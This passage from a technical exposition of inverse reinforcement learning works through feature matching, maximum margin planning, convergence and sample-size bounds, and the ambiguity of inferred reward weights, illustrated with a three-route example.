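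Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. In one, the designer inspects the collected policies and chooses one. At termination, no weight vector gives the expert a lead of more than ε over all of these policies, so at least one of them is nearly as good as the expert under the true weights. Which one depends on those weights, so the designer has to recognise it. For example, route A is worth 0.9 under weights (0.9, 0.1) but only 0.1 under (0.1, 0.9), while the expert's coin toss is worth 0.5 under both.

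The other way is to mix the policies. One more QP finds the proportions λⱼ that bring the average closest to the expert:

minimise ‖μ_E − Σⱼ λⱼμⱼ‖₂² subject to λⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ λⱼ = 1

At the start of each run, the machine draws one policy at random with these probabilities and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations equal the average, so the proof above applies to it. In the coin-toss case, each probability is one half, and the mixture has the same value as the expert under any weights.

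The mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies, where k is the number of features. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. With 15 features, 16 policies are enough, however many rounds the algorithm took, and a designer has to inspect at most 16.

The machine must draw once per run and not at every step. If one policy keeps to the left lane and another to the right, a driver who tossed a coin between them every second would weave across the road and spend time in the middle lane, which neither policy uses. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, give a formula that replaces the draw with a single randomised policy. In state s it takes action a with probability

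Σⱼ λⱼ ρⱼ(s, a) / Σₐ′ Σⱼ λⱼ ρⱼ(s, a′)

where ρⱼ is the occupancy measure of policy j. Each policy thus influences the choice in proportion to how often it visits the state. In the left lane, the left-lane policy accounts for almost all the visits, so the car stays there. The resulting policy has the same feature expectations as the mixture.

### The projection variant

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no QP solver in its main loop. Instead of comparing the expert with every earlier policy, it keeps one running average μ̄ of their feature expectations. In each round the weights are

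w = μ_E − μ̄

and the margin is the length of w. The planner finds the best policy for these weights, with feature expectations μ′. The running average then moves to the point nearest to μ_E on the line from μ̄ to μ′:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ′ − μ̄), with α = (μ′ − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ′ − μ̄‖₂²

This takes a few dot products. In the route example, μ̄ starts at A and the first weights are (−0.25, 0.75), for which the planner finds B. Then μ̄ moves to (0.5, 0.5), the next weights are (0.25, 0.25), and the planner finds C. The weights no longer have length 1, but scaling them doesn't change which policy is best.

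The original version still solves a QP at the end to find the mixing proportions. Zahavy and colleagues remove this step by updating the proportions each round, multiplying the existing ones by 1 − α and giving the new policy a proportion of α. They also restrict α to the range from 0 to 1. This makes no difference when μ_E is exact, but an estimate from recordings may be a point that no policy can reach. Without the restriction, α could then exceed 1 and make some policy's probability negative.

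Zahavy and colleagues show that the projection variant is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure for minimising a convex function over a convex set. The function is half the squared distance to μ_E, and the set is the convex hull of the feature expectations of all deterministic policies. Projecting μ_E onto that set directly would be impractical because there are so many deterministic policies. The Frank–Wolfe method only has to find the best policy for a linear reward, which is an ordinary planning problem.

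The simpler update can be slower. Suppose again that route C is closed and the expert tosses a coin between A and B, but the starting policy leaves the robot at the depot, with scores (0, 0). Ties go to A. The margins in successive rounds are:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QP version | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 | | |
| Projection variant | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

By round 3, both versions have found A and B. The QP version recalculates the proportions from scratch and drops the depot policy at once. In the projection version, the depot policy still has a proportion of 0.3, and each later round only multiplies it by 1 − α.

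Zahavy and colleagues address this with *away steps*, which move the average away from a policy that keeps it far from the expert. In the example, an away step from the position in round 3 would reduce the margin to 0.10, compared with 0.19 for an ordinary step. With away steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε) as the tolerance ε shrinks. The rate also depends on a geometric constant of the policy set. They leave open how to bound this constant from the properties of the MDP, so the theory does not give the size of the gain for a given problem. In their tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, away steps brought the learner closer to the expert in the same number of rounds. When Abbeel and Ng compared their two versions on a large grid, the projection variant converged slightly faster than the QP version.

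### How many rounds

The proof that the algorithm stops uses the triangle with corners at the running average μ̄, the expert's feature expectations μ_E and the new policy's feature expectations μ′. The new policy is optimal for the weights μ_E − μ̄, so its value under those weights is at least the expert's. This means that μ′ is at least as far from μ̄ as μ_E is, measured along the direction from μ̄ to μ_E. The angle at μ_E is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the perpendicular from μ_E meets the opposite side between μ̄ and μ′, at the point that becomes the new running average.

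Let d be the old distance from μ̄ to μ_E and d′ the new one, which is the height of the triangle. Each feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two points are further apart than D = √k/(1 − γ). The height is greatest when the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the side from μ_E to μ′ has length D. Hence

d′ ≤ dD / √(d² + D²), or equivalently 1/d′² ≥ 1/d² + 1/D²

Each round adds at least 1/D² to the inverse squared distance. The first distance is at most D, so after n rounds the distance is at most D/√(n + 1). It falls to ε or below within

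D²/ε² = k / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

rounds. The QP version satisfies the same bound, because the nearest point of the whole hull is at least as close as the nearest point on one line through it.

Abbeel and Ng's theorem has an extra factor of log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) because they use the slowest rate of progress, which applies when d = ε, for every round. Zahavy and colleagues removed the factor by applying known results on the Frank–Wolfe method. With k = 15, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound without the logarithm is 1,500 rounds, while Abbeel and Ng's calculation gives about 11,000. Abbeel and Ng's driving runs, with 15 features, stopped after 30 rounds, far fewer than either figure.

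The triangle argument assumes an exact planner. If the weights have length 1 and the planner's policy falls short of the best value by up to η, the distance still shrinks as long as it is greater than η, so the planner's error limits how close the algorithm is guaranteed to get. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, set a stricter limit, η ≤ ε². They analyse the planner with the weights μ_E − μ̄, which shrink as the average approaches the expert, so a fixed error matters more in later rounds. For ε = 0.1, the planner's error can be at most 0.01 instead of 0.1.

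### How many demonstrations

So far we have treated μ_E as exact, but in practice it is an average over m recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to be from its expected value. Multiplying a discounted feature total by 1 − γ gives a number between 0 and 1. The probability that the average of m such numbers is off by more than τ is at most 2 exp(−2τ²m). With k features, the probability that any of them is off by more than τ is at most 2k exp(−2τ²m).

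The proof allows half of ε for this error and half for the algorithm's own mismatch. If every feature expectation is accurate to within ε/(2√k), the whole vector is accurate to within ε/2, so τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Requiring that the probability of failure be at most δ gives

2k exp(−m(1 − γ)²ε²/(2k)) ≤ δ, or m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

With k = 15, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 19,200 trajectories. The largest possible value of any policy in this setting is 10, so ε = 1 is a rather loose tolerance. Halving ε quadruples the number of trajectories. Reducing δ to 0.005, with ε still at 1, raises the number only to about 26,100.

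The recordings also have to end, although the discounted totals sum over infinitely many steps. With γ = 0.9, the steps after the 44th can contribute at most 0.1 to any feature expectation, so stopping there adds little error.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a bound for a related algorithm in which k appears only inside the logarithm. When the absolute weights add up to at most 1, an error in the feature expectations changes the value by no more than the largest error in any one feature. Each feature expectation therefore has to be accurate only to within a fixed fraction of ε, however many features there are. Syed and Schapire believe that this part of their analysis also applies to the projection variant, citing a personal communication from Abbeel. With all other sources of error set to zero, their formula gives about 11,500 trajectories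 for 15 features and 15,700 for 150, while Abbeel and Ng's gives 261,000 for 150.

These numbers are sufficient, but much smaller ones may be enough. In the driving tests, Abbeel and Ng estimated the expert's feature expectations from a single two-minute recording for each driving style. Hoeffding's inequality covers even the worst case, in which the feature totals swing between their extremes from one trajectory to the next, but a driver with steady habits varies much less.

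### What the guarantee leaves out

The algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's weights. In the route example, an expert with weights (0.7, 0.3) and one with weights (0.3, 0.7) have the same feature expectations, so the algorithm returns (0.71, 0.71) for both. Arora and Doshi stress that matching feature expectations may not yield an accurate reward. The weights from intermediate rounds describe the expert even less reliably. Both experts value speed, but in round 1 the weight on speed was negative because A, the only policy found so far, was faster than the expert's route. Abbeel and Ng printed the weights behind their driving policies and found that they generally made intuitive sense, but noted that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

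The algorithm is also not designed to outperform the expert. Syed and Schapire point out that its guarantee is two-sided, so the learner does neither much better nor much worse than the expert. Suppose the expert takes a fourth route, D, which is slow and unsafe, with scores (0.3, 0.3). Starting from A, the algorithm finds B and then computes the weights (−0.71, −0.71). These weights penalize both speed and safety, which makes D the best route, so the algorithm copies the expert's bad choice and stops. Christiano observes that the method reproduces every quirk of the expert that the features can measure linearly. Guaranteeing better performance than the expert requires further assumptions, such as knowing in advance which features are desirable.

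A different problem arises when the learner cannot do something the expert did. In Christiano's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot learn to do. Collecting stars then distinguishes the human from every policy found, so the weights reward it, and a learner trained on them may score few points even if it could have matched the human's score. The final QP offers some protection, because if no available policy collects stars, the shortfall in stars is the same for all of them and the QP selects the mixture closest to the expert on the other features. A designer who uses the last policy instead lacks this protection. The margin also never falls below the shortfall, so the algorithm needs a limit on the number of rounds. Christiano proposes that the human look at the weights, stop collecting stars and demonstrate the game again.

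The guarantee also weakens if the true reward depends on something that the features do not capture. Suppose it equals w · φ(s) + r(s), where the unexplained part r(s) is never larger in size than r_max. Over a whole run, this part can add or subtract at most r_max/(1 − γ) from the value of any policy. Matching the expert's features therefore leaves a gap of at most

ε + 2r_max/(1 − γ)

Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, since a small omission causes a small loss. But the multiplier is 20 when γ = 0.9, so an unexplained reward of 0.05 per step can cause a loss as large as the whole tolerance of ε = 1. The bound also depends on the worst state. If the designer forgets a feature for collisions, r_max is large and the bound is almost uninformative, although the actual loss depends on how much more often the learner crashes than the expert.

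More features make such omissions less likely, and a set with one feature per state-action pair can express any reward. But a 16 × 16 grid with five actions has 1,280 such pairs, and with that many features, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 2.8 million trajectories for the same tolerance and confidence.

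## Requiring a larger margin over worse plans

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learns a policy for the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations. But an outdoor robot often has to cross terrain for which nobody has drawn a route, after an operator has drawn good routes on a few other maps. Ratliff and colleagues designed *maximum margin planning* for this case. It looks for a single set of reward weights under which each demonstrated plan is the best one on its own map, and the robot then uses those weights to plan on new maps.

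A *plan* here is a policy for one map, often a path from a start to a goal. Each of the n training examples has a map with its features and transition probabilities, a start, a goal and a demonstrated plan. The maps can differ in size and layout because they share only the list of features and the weights.

### A margin that depends on the alternative

In the QP form of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the expert must beat every alternative by 1. For paths this makes little sense. A path that leaves the demonstrated route for one cell of the map is nearly as good as the demonstration, yet the program would demand the same lead over it as over a path through a lake. Ratliff and colleagues let the designer set a *loss* ℓ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state-action pair, which measures how bad it is to be there when the demonstrator was not. The loss of a plan with occupancy measure ρ is the total

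L(ρ) = Σ ℓ(s, a) ρ(s, a)

and the demonstrated plan has to beat the alternative by at least this amount.

The simplest loss for a path is the number of its cells that the demonstrator did not visit. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results when they smoothed the loss so that cells near the demonstrated path add less to it than distant ones. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell's *Learning to Search*, which extends the method to nonlinear rewards, explains that smoothing helps when the demonstrations are noisy. Where actions have random outcomes, the loss can instead penalize choosing a different action from the demonstrator's in the states that the demonstrator reached. The loss must be a sum over state-action pairs, as the reward is, so that a planner can add the two together.

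Let μᵢ be the feature expectations of the demonstrated plan in example i, and μᵢ(ρ) those of another plan on the same map. The program is to

minimise (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ² + (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w · μᵢ + ξᵢ ≥ w · μᵢ(ρ) + Lᵢ(ρ) for every example i and every plan ρ on its map

Each map has one slack variable ξᵢ, the largest amount by which the demonstration falls short of a required lead on that map. The λ term keeps the weights small, as in the earlier quadratic programs, and lowering λ gives more priority to the margins. The original version also lets the user square the slack or weight the examples so that long paths don't dominate short ones.

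### One inequality per state-action pair

The program has a constraint for every plan, which is far too many to write out. But if the constraint holds for the plan with the largest right-hand side, it holds for all of them. Finding that plan is an ordinary planning problem with the reward w · φ(s, a) + ℓ(s, a), and as a linear program over occupancy measures it is to

maximise Σ (w · φ(s, a) + ℓ(s, a)) ρ(s, a)

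subject to the flow constraints and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0

This maximum depends on the weights, which are themselves unknown, so it cannot go into a QP as it stands. *Linear programming duality* solves the problem. Every LP that maximises has a partner that minimises, with one variable for each constraint of the first and one constraint for each of its variables. If both have solutions, their optimal values are equal. The flow constraints number one per state, so the partner has one variable v(s) per state. Oh, in *Robot Learning*, derives it line by line, and with a discount factor it reads

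minimise Σ p₀(s) v(s)

subject to v(s) ≥ w · φ(s, a) + ℓ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a

One can check directly that such a v limits the value of every plan. Multiply each inequality by ρ(s, a) and add them all up. The flow constraints cancel every term in v except Σ p₀(s) v(s), which is therefore at least as large as the plan's reward and loss together. Duality adds that the smallest of these limits is exactly the value of the best plan. The whole program becomes

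minimise (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ² + (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to, for every example i,

w · μᵢ + ξᵢ ≥ Σ p₀(s) vᵢ(s)

vᵢ(s) ≥ w · φ(s, a) + ℓ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) vᵢ(s′) for every s and a

with the weights, the slacks and the values vᵢ all as unknowns. The constraint does not have to mention the minimum over vᵢ, because the solver is free to use whichever vᵢ makes it easiest to satisfy. For a 16 × 16 grid with five actions, this gives 1,281 inequalities per map.

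The inequalities resemble those in Dong's QP, which used the values of the expert's policy and so required the observer to know the expert's action in every state. These inequalities use the values of the best competing plan instead. The only information they need about the expert is μᵢ, which the observer can get from a single demonstrated path.

A program of polynomial size can still be too large to solve. A terrain map of 1,000 × 1,000 cells with eight possible moves from each cell adds eight million inequalities. In *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) call a direct solution intractable in practice, for much the same reasons that linear programming is impractical for large MDPs. Specialised planners such as A*, which searches for the optimal path without examining the whole map, are much faster.

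### Planning with a handicap

To make use of such planners, Ratliff and colleagues remove the constraints. At the optimum each slack is as small as its constraints allow, so it equals the largest shortfall on its map. Substituting that expression gives the *hinge-loss* form, which is to minimise

c(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ (max over ρ of [w · μᵢ(ρ) + Lᵢ(ρ)] − w · μᵢ)

A map contributes zero when the demonstration has every required lead. Its contribution is never negative, because the demonstrated plan is one of the candidates and has no loss. The contribution is also an upper limit on the loss of the plan that the robot would actually choose. If ρ̂ is the best plan for the weights w, its value is at least that of the demonstration, and so

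Lᵢ(ρ̂) ≤ w · μᵢ(ρ̂) + Lᵢ(ρ̂) − w · μᵢ ≤ max over ρ of [w · μᵢ(ρ) + Lᵢ(ρ)] − w · μᵢ

The upper bound is much easier to minimise than Lᵢ(ρ̂) itself because it is convex and continuous, whereas Lᵢ(ρ̂) jumps whenever a small change in the weights makes a different plan the best.

It does have kinks, where two plans tie for the maximum and there is no gradient. A *subgradient* at w is any vector g that satisfies c(w′) ≥ c(w) + g · (w′ − w) for every w′, and where the function is smooth it is the ordinary gradient. Let ρᵢ* be a plan that attains the maximum on map i at the current weights. As the weights change, the score of this fixed plan changes linearly with slope μᵢ(ρᵢ*), and it never exceeds the maximum. A subgradient of the whole objective is therefore

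g = λw + (1/n) Σᵢ (μᵢ(ρᵢ*) − μᵢ)

and a step of size α against it gives

w ← (1 − αλ)w + (α/n) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μᵢ(ρᵢ*))

The algorithm repeats three operations, starting from zero weights:

1. On each map, add the loss to the current reward and run the planner.
2. Move the weights towards the demonstrated plan's feature totals and away from the planner's, and shrink them slightly.
3. If the weights have left the permitted range, move them back into it.

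A* requires positive costs, meaning negative rewards. When no feature is negative, the third operation can keep rewards from being positive by setting any positive weight to zero. Designers can also use this operation to impose what they already know, for instance that one kind of ground costs at least twice as much as another.

Adding the loss during training makes deviations from the expert's behavior score higher than they will in use. The three-route example, where the expert takes C, illustrates this. Suppose A and B each have a loss of 1, the step size is 1 and λ is 0. Ties for the best route go to C if it is among them, and otherwise to A.

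| Steps taken | Weights (speed, safety) | A plus loss | B plus loss | C | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | A |
| 1 | (−0.25, 0.75) | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.38 | B |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | A |
| 3 | (0.25, 1.25) | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.13 | B |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | A |
| 8 | (2, 2) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | C |

After two steps, a robot planning without the loss would already take C, which is worth 0.75 against 0.5 for the others. With the loss, the updates continue for six more steps, until C leads by the full margin.

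### How the loss sets the trade-off

With λ at 0, the procedure stops at the first weights that satisfy the margins. Here these happen to be the shortest ones. With a positive λ up to 0.125, slack is too expensive to use in this example, and the program reduces to

minimise ½(w₁² + w₂²)

subject to 0.75w₂ − 0.25w₁ ≥ L_A and 0.75w₁ − 0.25w₂ ≥ L_B

The first constraint is C's lead over A and the second its lead over B. Both hold with equality at the solution, which is

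w₁ = (L_A + 3L_B)/2 and w₂ = (3L_A + L_B)/2

| Loss of A | Loss of B | Weights (speed, safety) | Speed : safety | Best route if C closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 2) | 1 : 1 | A and B tie |
| 1 | 0.2 | (0.8, 1.6) | 1 : 2 | B |
| 0.2 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 2 : 1 | A |

The expert did the same thing in all three rows. Between the first row and the second, the designer only declared B a less serious mistake than A, and the inferred expert now values safety twice as much as speed. Other losses give other ratios, anywhere between 1 : 3 and 3 : 1, which is also the range in which C is the best route. The ratio inferred within the range set by the expert's behaviour therefore depends on the designer's choice of loss.

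Ratliff and colleagues recommend this as a way to build in prior knowledge. A designer who knows that some places are dangerous can give them a high loss, and plans that maximize the learned reward will then keep well clear of them. This is a defect for someone who wants to know how the expert weighed speed against safety, because the learned reward partly reflects the losses the designer chose.

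Tsochantaridis and colleagues (2005) instead keep the required margin at 1 and multiply the penalty for missing it by the loss. In the route example, the solution meets every margin when the penalty on slack is large enough, so this version returns (2, 2) for any positive losses. But finding the worst alternative requires maximising the product of loss and shortfall, which an ordinary planner cannot do because that product is not a sum over state-action pairs.

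Equally good plans cause a different problem. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that maximum margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. Suppose a parallel road has the same scores as C but a loss of 1, because the expert didn't take it. No weights can separate the two, so the slack is at least 1. The map has only one slack variable, so this slack also reduces the required leads over A and B to zero, and the program returns zero weights. A smoothed loss helps. If the parallel road runs close by and has a loss of only 0.3, the slack is 0.3, the other two leads must be at least 0.7, and the weights are (1.4, 1.4).

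The units of the features can matter too. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues point out that a feature with ten times the range of another is likely to dominate the reward, because a small weight on it has as much effect as a large weight on the other.

### Convergence and regret

The batch theorem concerns how close the weights come to w*, the unique minimiser of c. It assumes a constant step size α of at most 1/λ, and that no subgradient in a region around the minimum is longer than some number G. After t steps,

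‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + αG²/λ

The proof takes two lines. Because of the term (λ/2)‖w‖², the objective curves upwards at least as fast as that term does, which gives g · (wₜ − w*) ≥ (λ/2)‖wₜ − w*‖². Expanding the squared distance after one step then yields

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2αg · (wₜ − w*) + α²‖g‖²

≤ (1 − αλ)‖wₜ − w*‖² + α²G²

and the contributions of the last term over all steps add up to at most αG²/λ.

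The first part of the bound shrinks by a constant factor per step, which is what Ratliff and colleagues mean by linear convergence. The second part does not shrink, so the theorem only guarantees that the weights reach a region around w*. In the route example with both losses equal to 1 and λ = 0.1, G is about 1.1. With a step size of 0.1, the weights are guaranteed to end up within 1.1 of w*, which is poor for weights of length 2.83. A step size of 0.001 reduces this limit to 0.11 but needs about a hundred times as many steps. With step sizes that decrease in proportion to 1/t, the weights converge to w* itself, but more slowly.

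The second theorem is for a robot that learns on the job. In round i it receives a map, plans with its current weights, sees what the expert would have done, and takes one subgradient step of size 1/(iλ). The theorem assumes that the features in each state have length at most 1, and that some weight vector w* would have satisfied every margin on every map without slack. The robot's total loss over n rounds is then at most

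(1/λ)(1 + ln n) + nλ‖w*‖²

Choosing λ = √(1 + ln n) / (‖w*‖√n) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is 2‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). Ratliff and colleagues print this result without the factor of 2. The sum grows more slowly than n, so the average loss per round tends to zero. If w* has length 3, the average is at most 1.42 after 100 rounds and 0.19 after 10,000. The user has to know n and the length of w* beforehand to set λ.

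The limit of 1 on the features must apply to their totals over a whole plan, which is a stronger assumption than the wording states. Suppose there is one feature, equal to +1 in each of the 100 cells of the demonstrated path and −1 in each of the 100 cells of the only alternative, and each cell off the demonstrated path adds a loss of 1. A weight of 0.5 gives the required lead of 100, so the bound on the loss in the first round is 1. But the robot starts with zero weights, under which the two paths tie, so it may choose the alternative and incur a loss of 100. If the designer divides the feature by 100, the totals are within the limit, the necessary weight rises to 50, and the bound rises to 100.

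A year later, *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, dropped the assumption that some weights satisfy every margin. Its bound holds for any comparison vector w* and includes an added term for w*'s total shortfall over the same rounds. When no weights fit the demonstrations well, this term grows in proportion to n, so the average loss may not approach zero.

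They also cover maps without demonstrations, provided they come from the same distribution as the training maps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new map is at most the average shortfall recorded during training plus √(2 ln(1/δ)/n). For 1,000 maps, δ = 0.05 and losses between 0 and 1, the extra term is 0.077. The guarantee applies to the average of the weight vectors from all rounds, and the bound has no term for the number of cells in a map.

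On large maps, the robot often has to use an approximate planner. Ratliff and colleagues show that a planner that always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best score produces an approximate subgradient of that score. They also show that following approximate subgradients of the objective with a 10 per cent error multiplies the limit of the average loss by at most 1.11. They acknowledge that the first result doesn't establish the condition the second requires. The planner's error is a fraction of a plan's full score, while the second result needs an error that is a fraction of the objective, which can be far smaller.

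### Matching features or matching plans

Maximum margin planning and feature matching are closer than their descriptions suggest. Take a single map, set the loss to zero and λ to 1, and write the weights as w = μ_E − μ̄, as in Abbeel and Ng's projection variant. If the planner's new policy has feature expectations μ′, the subgradient step is

w ← (1 − α)w + α(μ_E − μ′) = μ_E − [(1 − α)μ̄ + αμ′]

which is the projection update. Neu and Szepesvári (2008), in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat the projection algorithm as a special case of maximum margin planning. Without a loss, however, the objective is smallest at zero weights whenever some mixture of policies can match the expert. Abbeel and Ng can accept this because they keep the policies found along the way. A robot that has to plan on a new map needs the weights, and the loss is what keeps them away from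 zero.

Ratliff and colleagues argue that feature matching assumes more than imitation needs. A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations is nearly as good as the expert under every linear reward, but a robot imitating a route needs only one reward that leads it along that route. They also say that matching assumes the expert acts nearly optimally in the modelled MDP and the learner can reproduce the expert's feature expectations. *Learning to Search* calls feature matching "over-constrained and ill-posed". It is over-constrained because the demonstrator does not act in the planner's MDP, so on real problems an optimal policy with the same feature totals almost never exists. It is ill-posed because infinitely many mixtures of policies can have those totals, and they may behave very differently.

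Part of this criticism does not apply to Abbeel and Ng, who do not require an optimal expert and can match a suboptimal one with a mixture of policies. The objection that the demonstration may be unachievable is stronger, although their final QP offers some protection. Ziebart and colleagues agree that matching is ambiguous but still require it. They choose the maximum-entropy distribution over paths that satisfies this requirement, which adds no preferences among paths beyond those the features imply.

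The more demanding requirement also gives a more valuable guarantee, because it covers the expert's unknown true reward, provided that reward is linear in the features. The theorems for maximum margin planning bound only the loss that the designer wrote down. For example, a path that leaves a 100-cell demonstration for one cell has a loss of 1 whether that cell is grass or the edge of a cliff. Syed and Schapire make the same distinction, noting that mimicking the expert was an explicit goal of Ratliff and colleagues.

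If the true reward is bounded, a small loss limits how much worse the robot's path can be than the demonstration. Suppose each cell is worth between −1 and 1, and the robot's path has as many cells as the demonstration and visits none twice. If k of its cells are off the demonstrated path, its total reward is at most 2k lower. This limit is reassuring when k is 1 or 2, but on a path of 100 cells with k = 30 it is 60. A large loss doesn't necessarily mean the path is worse, since a parallel road of equal value can have the maximum loss.

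Neu and Szepesvári compared the two approaches on a task where the only aim is imitation. They treated the grammatical analysis of a sentence as a sequence of decisions and trained parsers on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences. Maximum margin planning and the maximum-entropy method both did significantly better than the projection algorithm. Parsers are scored on their agreement with the annotated trees, which is close to what the loss measures, so the comparison favours a method that trains on such a loss. It does not show which method would do better under an expert's unknown reward.

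## How far behaviour determines the reward weights

In the three-route example, changing the designer's loss changed the inferred weight on safety relative to speed, but only within the range where C is the best route. The *feasible reward set* generalises this range to include every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Narrowing the set requires new observations or a further assumption about the expert.

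### A cone of weights

For a linear reward, the feasible weights are those that satisfy

w · (μ_E − μ(π)) ≥ 0 for every policy π

Each inequality excludes the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The remaining weights form a convex *cone*, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points and the sum of any two of them.

In the route example, C is at least as good as A when 3w₂ ≥ w₁, and at least as good as B when 3w₁ ≥ w₂. The ratio of the speed weight to the safety weight must therefore lie between 1 : 3 and 3 : 1, which leaves a wedge of 53 degrees out of 360. This one choice rules out 85 per cent of all directions. If the expert had taken A, the wedge would span 153 degrees, because A suits anyone who cares mainly about speed, including people who dislike safety.

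*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) builds the same cone from one inequality for each state and alternative action, as in Ng and Russell's condition. If the observer has only demonstrations, the cone uses only the inequalities for the demonstrated state-action pairs, which can enlarge it but not shrink it.

A solver doesn't need the full list of policies either. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use linear programming duality to describe the set. With linear features, their condition is that some state values v satisfy

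Σ p₀(s) v(s) = w · μ_E

v(s) ≥ w · φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a

The inequalities make the left side of the equation an upper limit on the value of every policy, as in maximum margin planning. The equation requires the expert's policy to reach that limit. Replacing the equation with an inequality allows the expert to fall short by a specified amount. The constraints are linear in w and v, so two linear programs can find the smallest and largest feasible values of any weight. With the weight on safety fixed at 1, they would give a minimum of 1/3 and a maximum of 3 for the weight on speed.

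The cone always contains the zero reward and may contain nothing else. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves that zero is the only linear reward in the cone when no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of other actions at any stage. Suppose the expert takes A on some days and B on others, while C and the slow, unsafe route D, with scores (0.3, 0.3), are also available. A and B are equally good only if the two weights are equal. C beats both if the common weight is positive, and D beats both if it is negative, so both weights must be zero.

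Reporting the whole set of rewards consistent with the behaviour would be the most honest answer, but it is often impractical. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that no method can estimate this set efficiently when there are very many states, even in *linear MDPs*, where both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear in known features.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

*Scale* is the most harmless source of ambiguity, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Scale matters, however, if a designer wants to add another term, such as fuel cost, to the inferred reward.

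*Potential-based shaping* changes the reward without changing which policies are best. Choose any number h(s) for each state and let

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Along a trajectory, the discounted h(s) added on entering a state s cancels the h(s) subtracted on leaving it. Only −h(s₀) remains, so every policy's value changes by the same amount, the average of −h over the starting states.

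Shaping becomes a problem when the reward is reused in a new environment. Suppose h is 10 on a toll road and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The shaped reward adds 9 for the turn onto the toll road and subtracts 10 one step later, which, after discounting, cancels the 9. If roadworks later divert the same turn onto another street, the robot still gets the 9 but the 10 is never subtracted.

*Redundant features* have a similar effect. Suppose a three-lane road has one feature per lane, equal to 1 when the car is in that lane and 0 otherwise. The three features always add up to 1, so raising all three weights by 0.5 adds 5 to the value of every policy when γ is 0.9. Redundancy can also depend on the environment. If the safe roads in one city are exactly the wide ones, an observer there cannot tell how much of the weight belongs to safety and how much to width. The split will matter in a city with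 narrow safe roads.

A change Δw to the weights is undetectable for either of these reasons exactly when Δw · μ(π) is the same for every policy. A short feature list therefore removes much of the ambiguity from shaping, because few shaping terms are weighted sums of the listed features. In the earlier two-state example, a reward for each state-action pair would leave two free potentials. Ng and Russell's rewards depend only on the state, and there the only possible shaping is to add a constant. The ambiguity shrinks because the designer assumes that the listed features can express the true reward, which helps only if that assumption is correct.

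The last source is *untested alternatives*. An expert who never drives into a lake shows that the lake is worse than the road, but a penalty of 10 and a penalty of 10,000 may explain this equally well. States that no policy can reach give no information. In the route example, the range from 1 : 3 to 3 : 1 is wide because the expert had only two other routes to reject, and more observations of the expert taking C would not narrow it.

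### Rules for choosing one reward

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have no general consensus on how to select a reward from the set. Rules for selecting one can disagree even in a small problem. If a further route, E, with scores (0.9, 0.5), were also open and the expert still took C, the ratio of the speed weight to the safety weight would have to lie between 1:3 and 5:3.

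| Rule | Weights (speed, safety) | Speed : safety | Best route if C and E close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin, Euclidean length 1 | (0.49, 0.87) | 1 : 1.8 | B |
| Average of feasible weights of length at most 1 | (0.41, 0.51) | 1 : 1.25 | B |
| Average of feasible weights between −1 and 1 | (0.53, 0.62) | 1 : 1.17 | B |
| Closest to a prior belief of (0.9, 0.3) | (0.79, 0.48) | 5 : 3 | A |
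| Closest to a prior belief of (0.3, 0.6) | (0.30, 0.60) | 1 : 2 | B |

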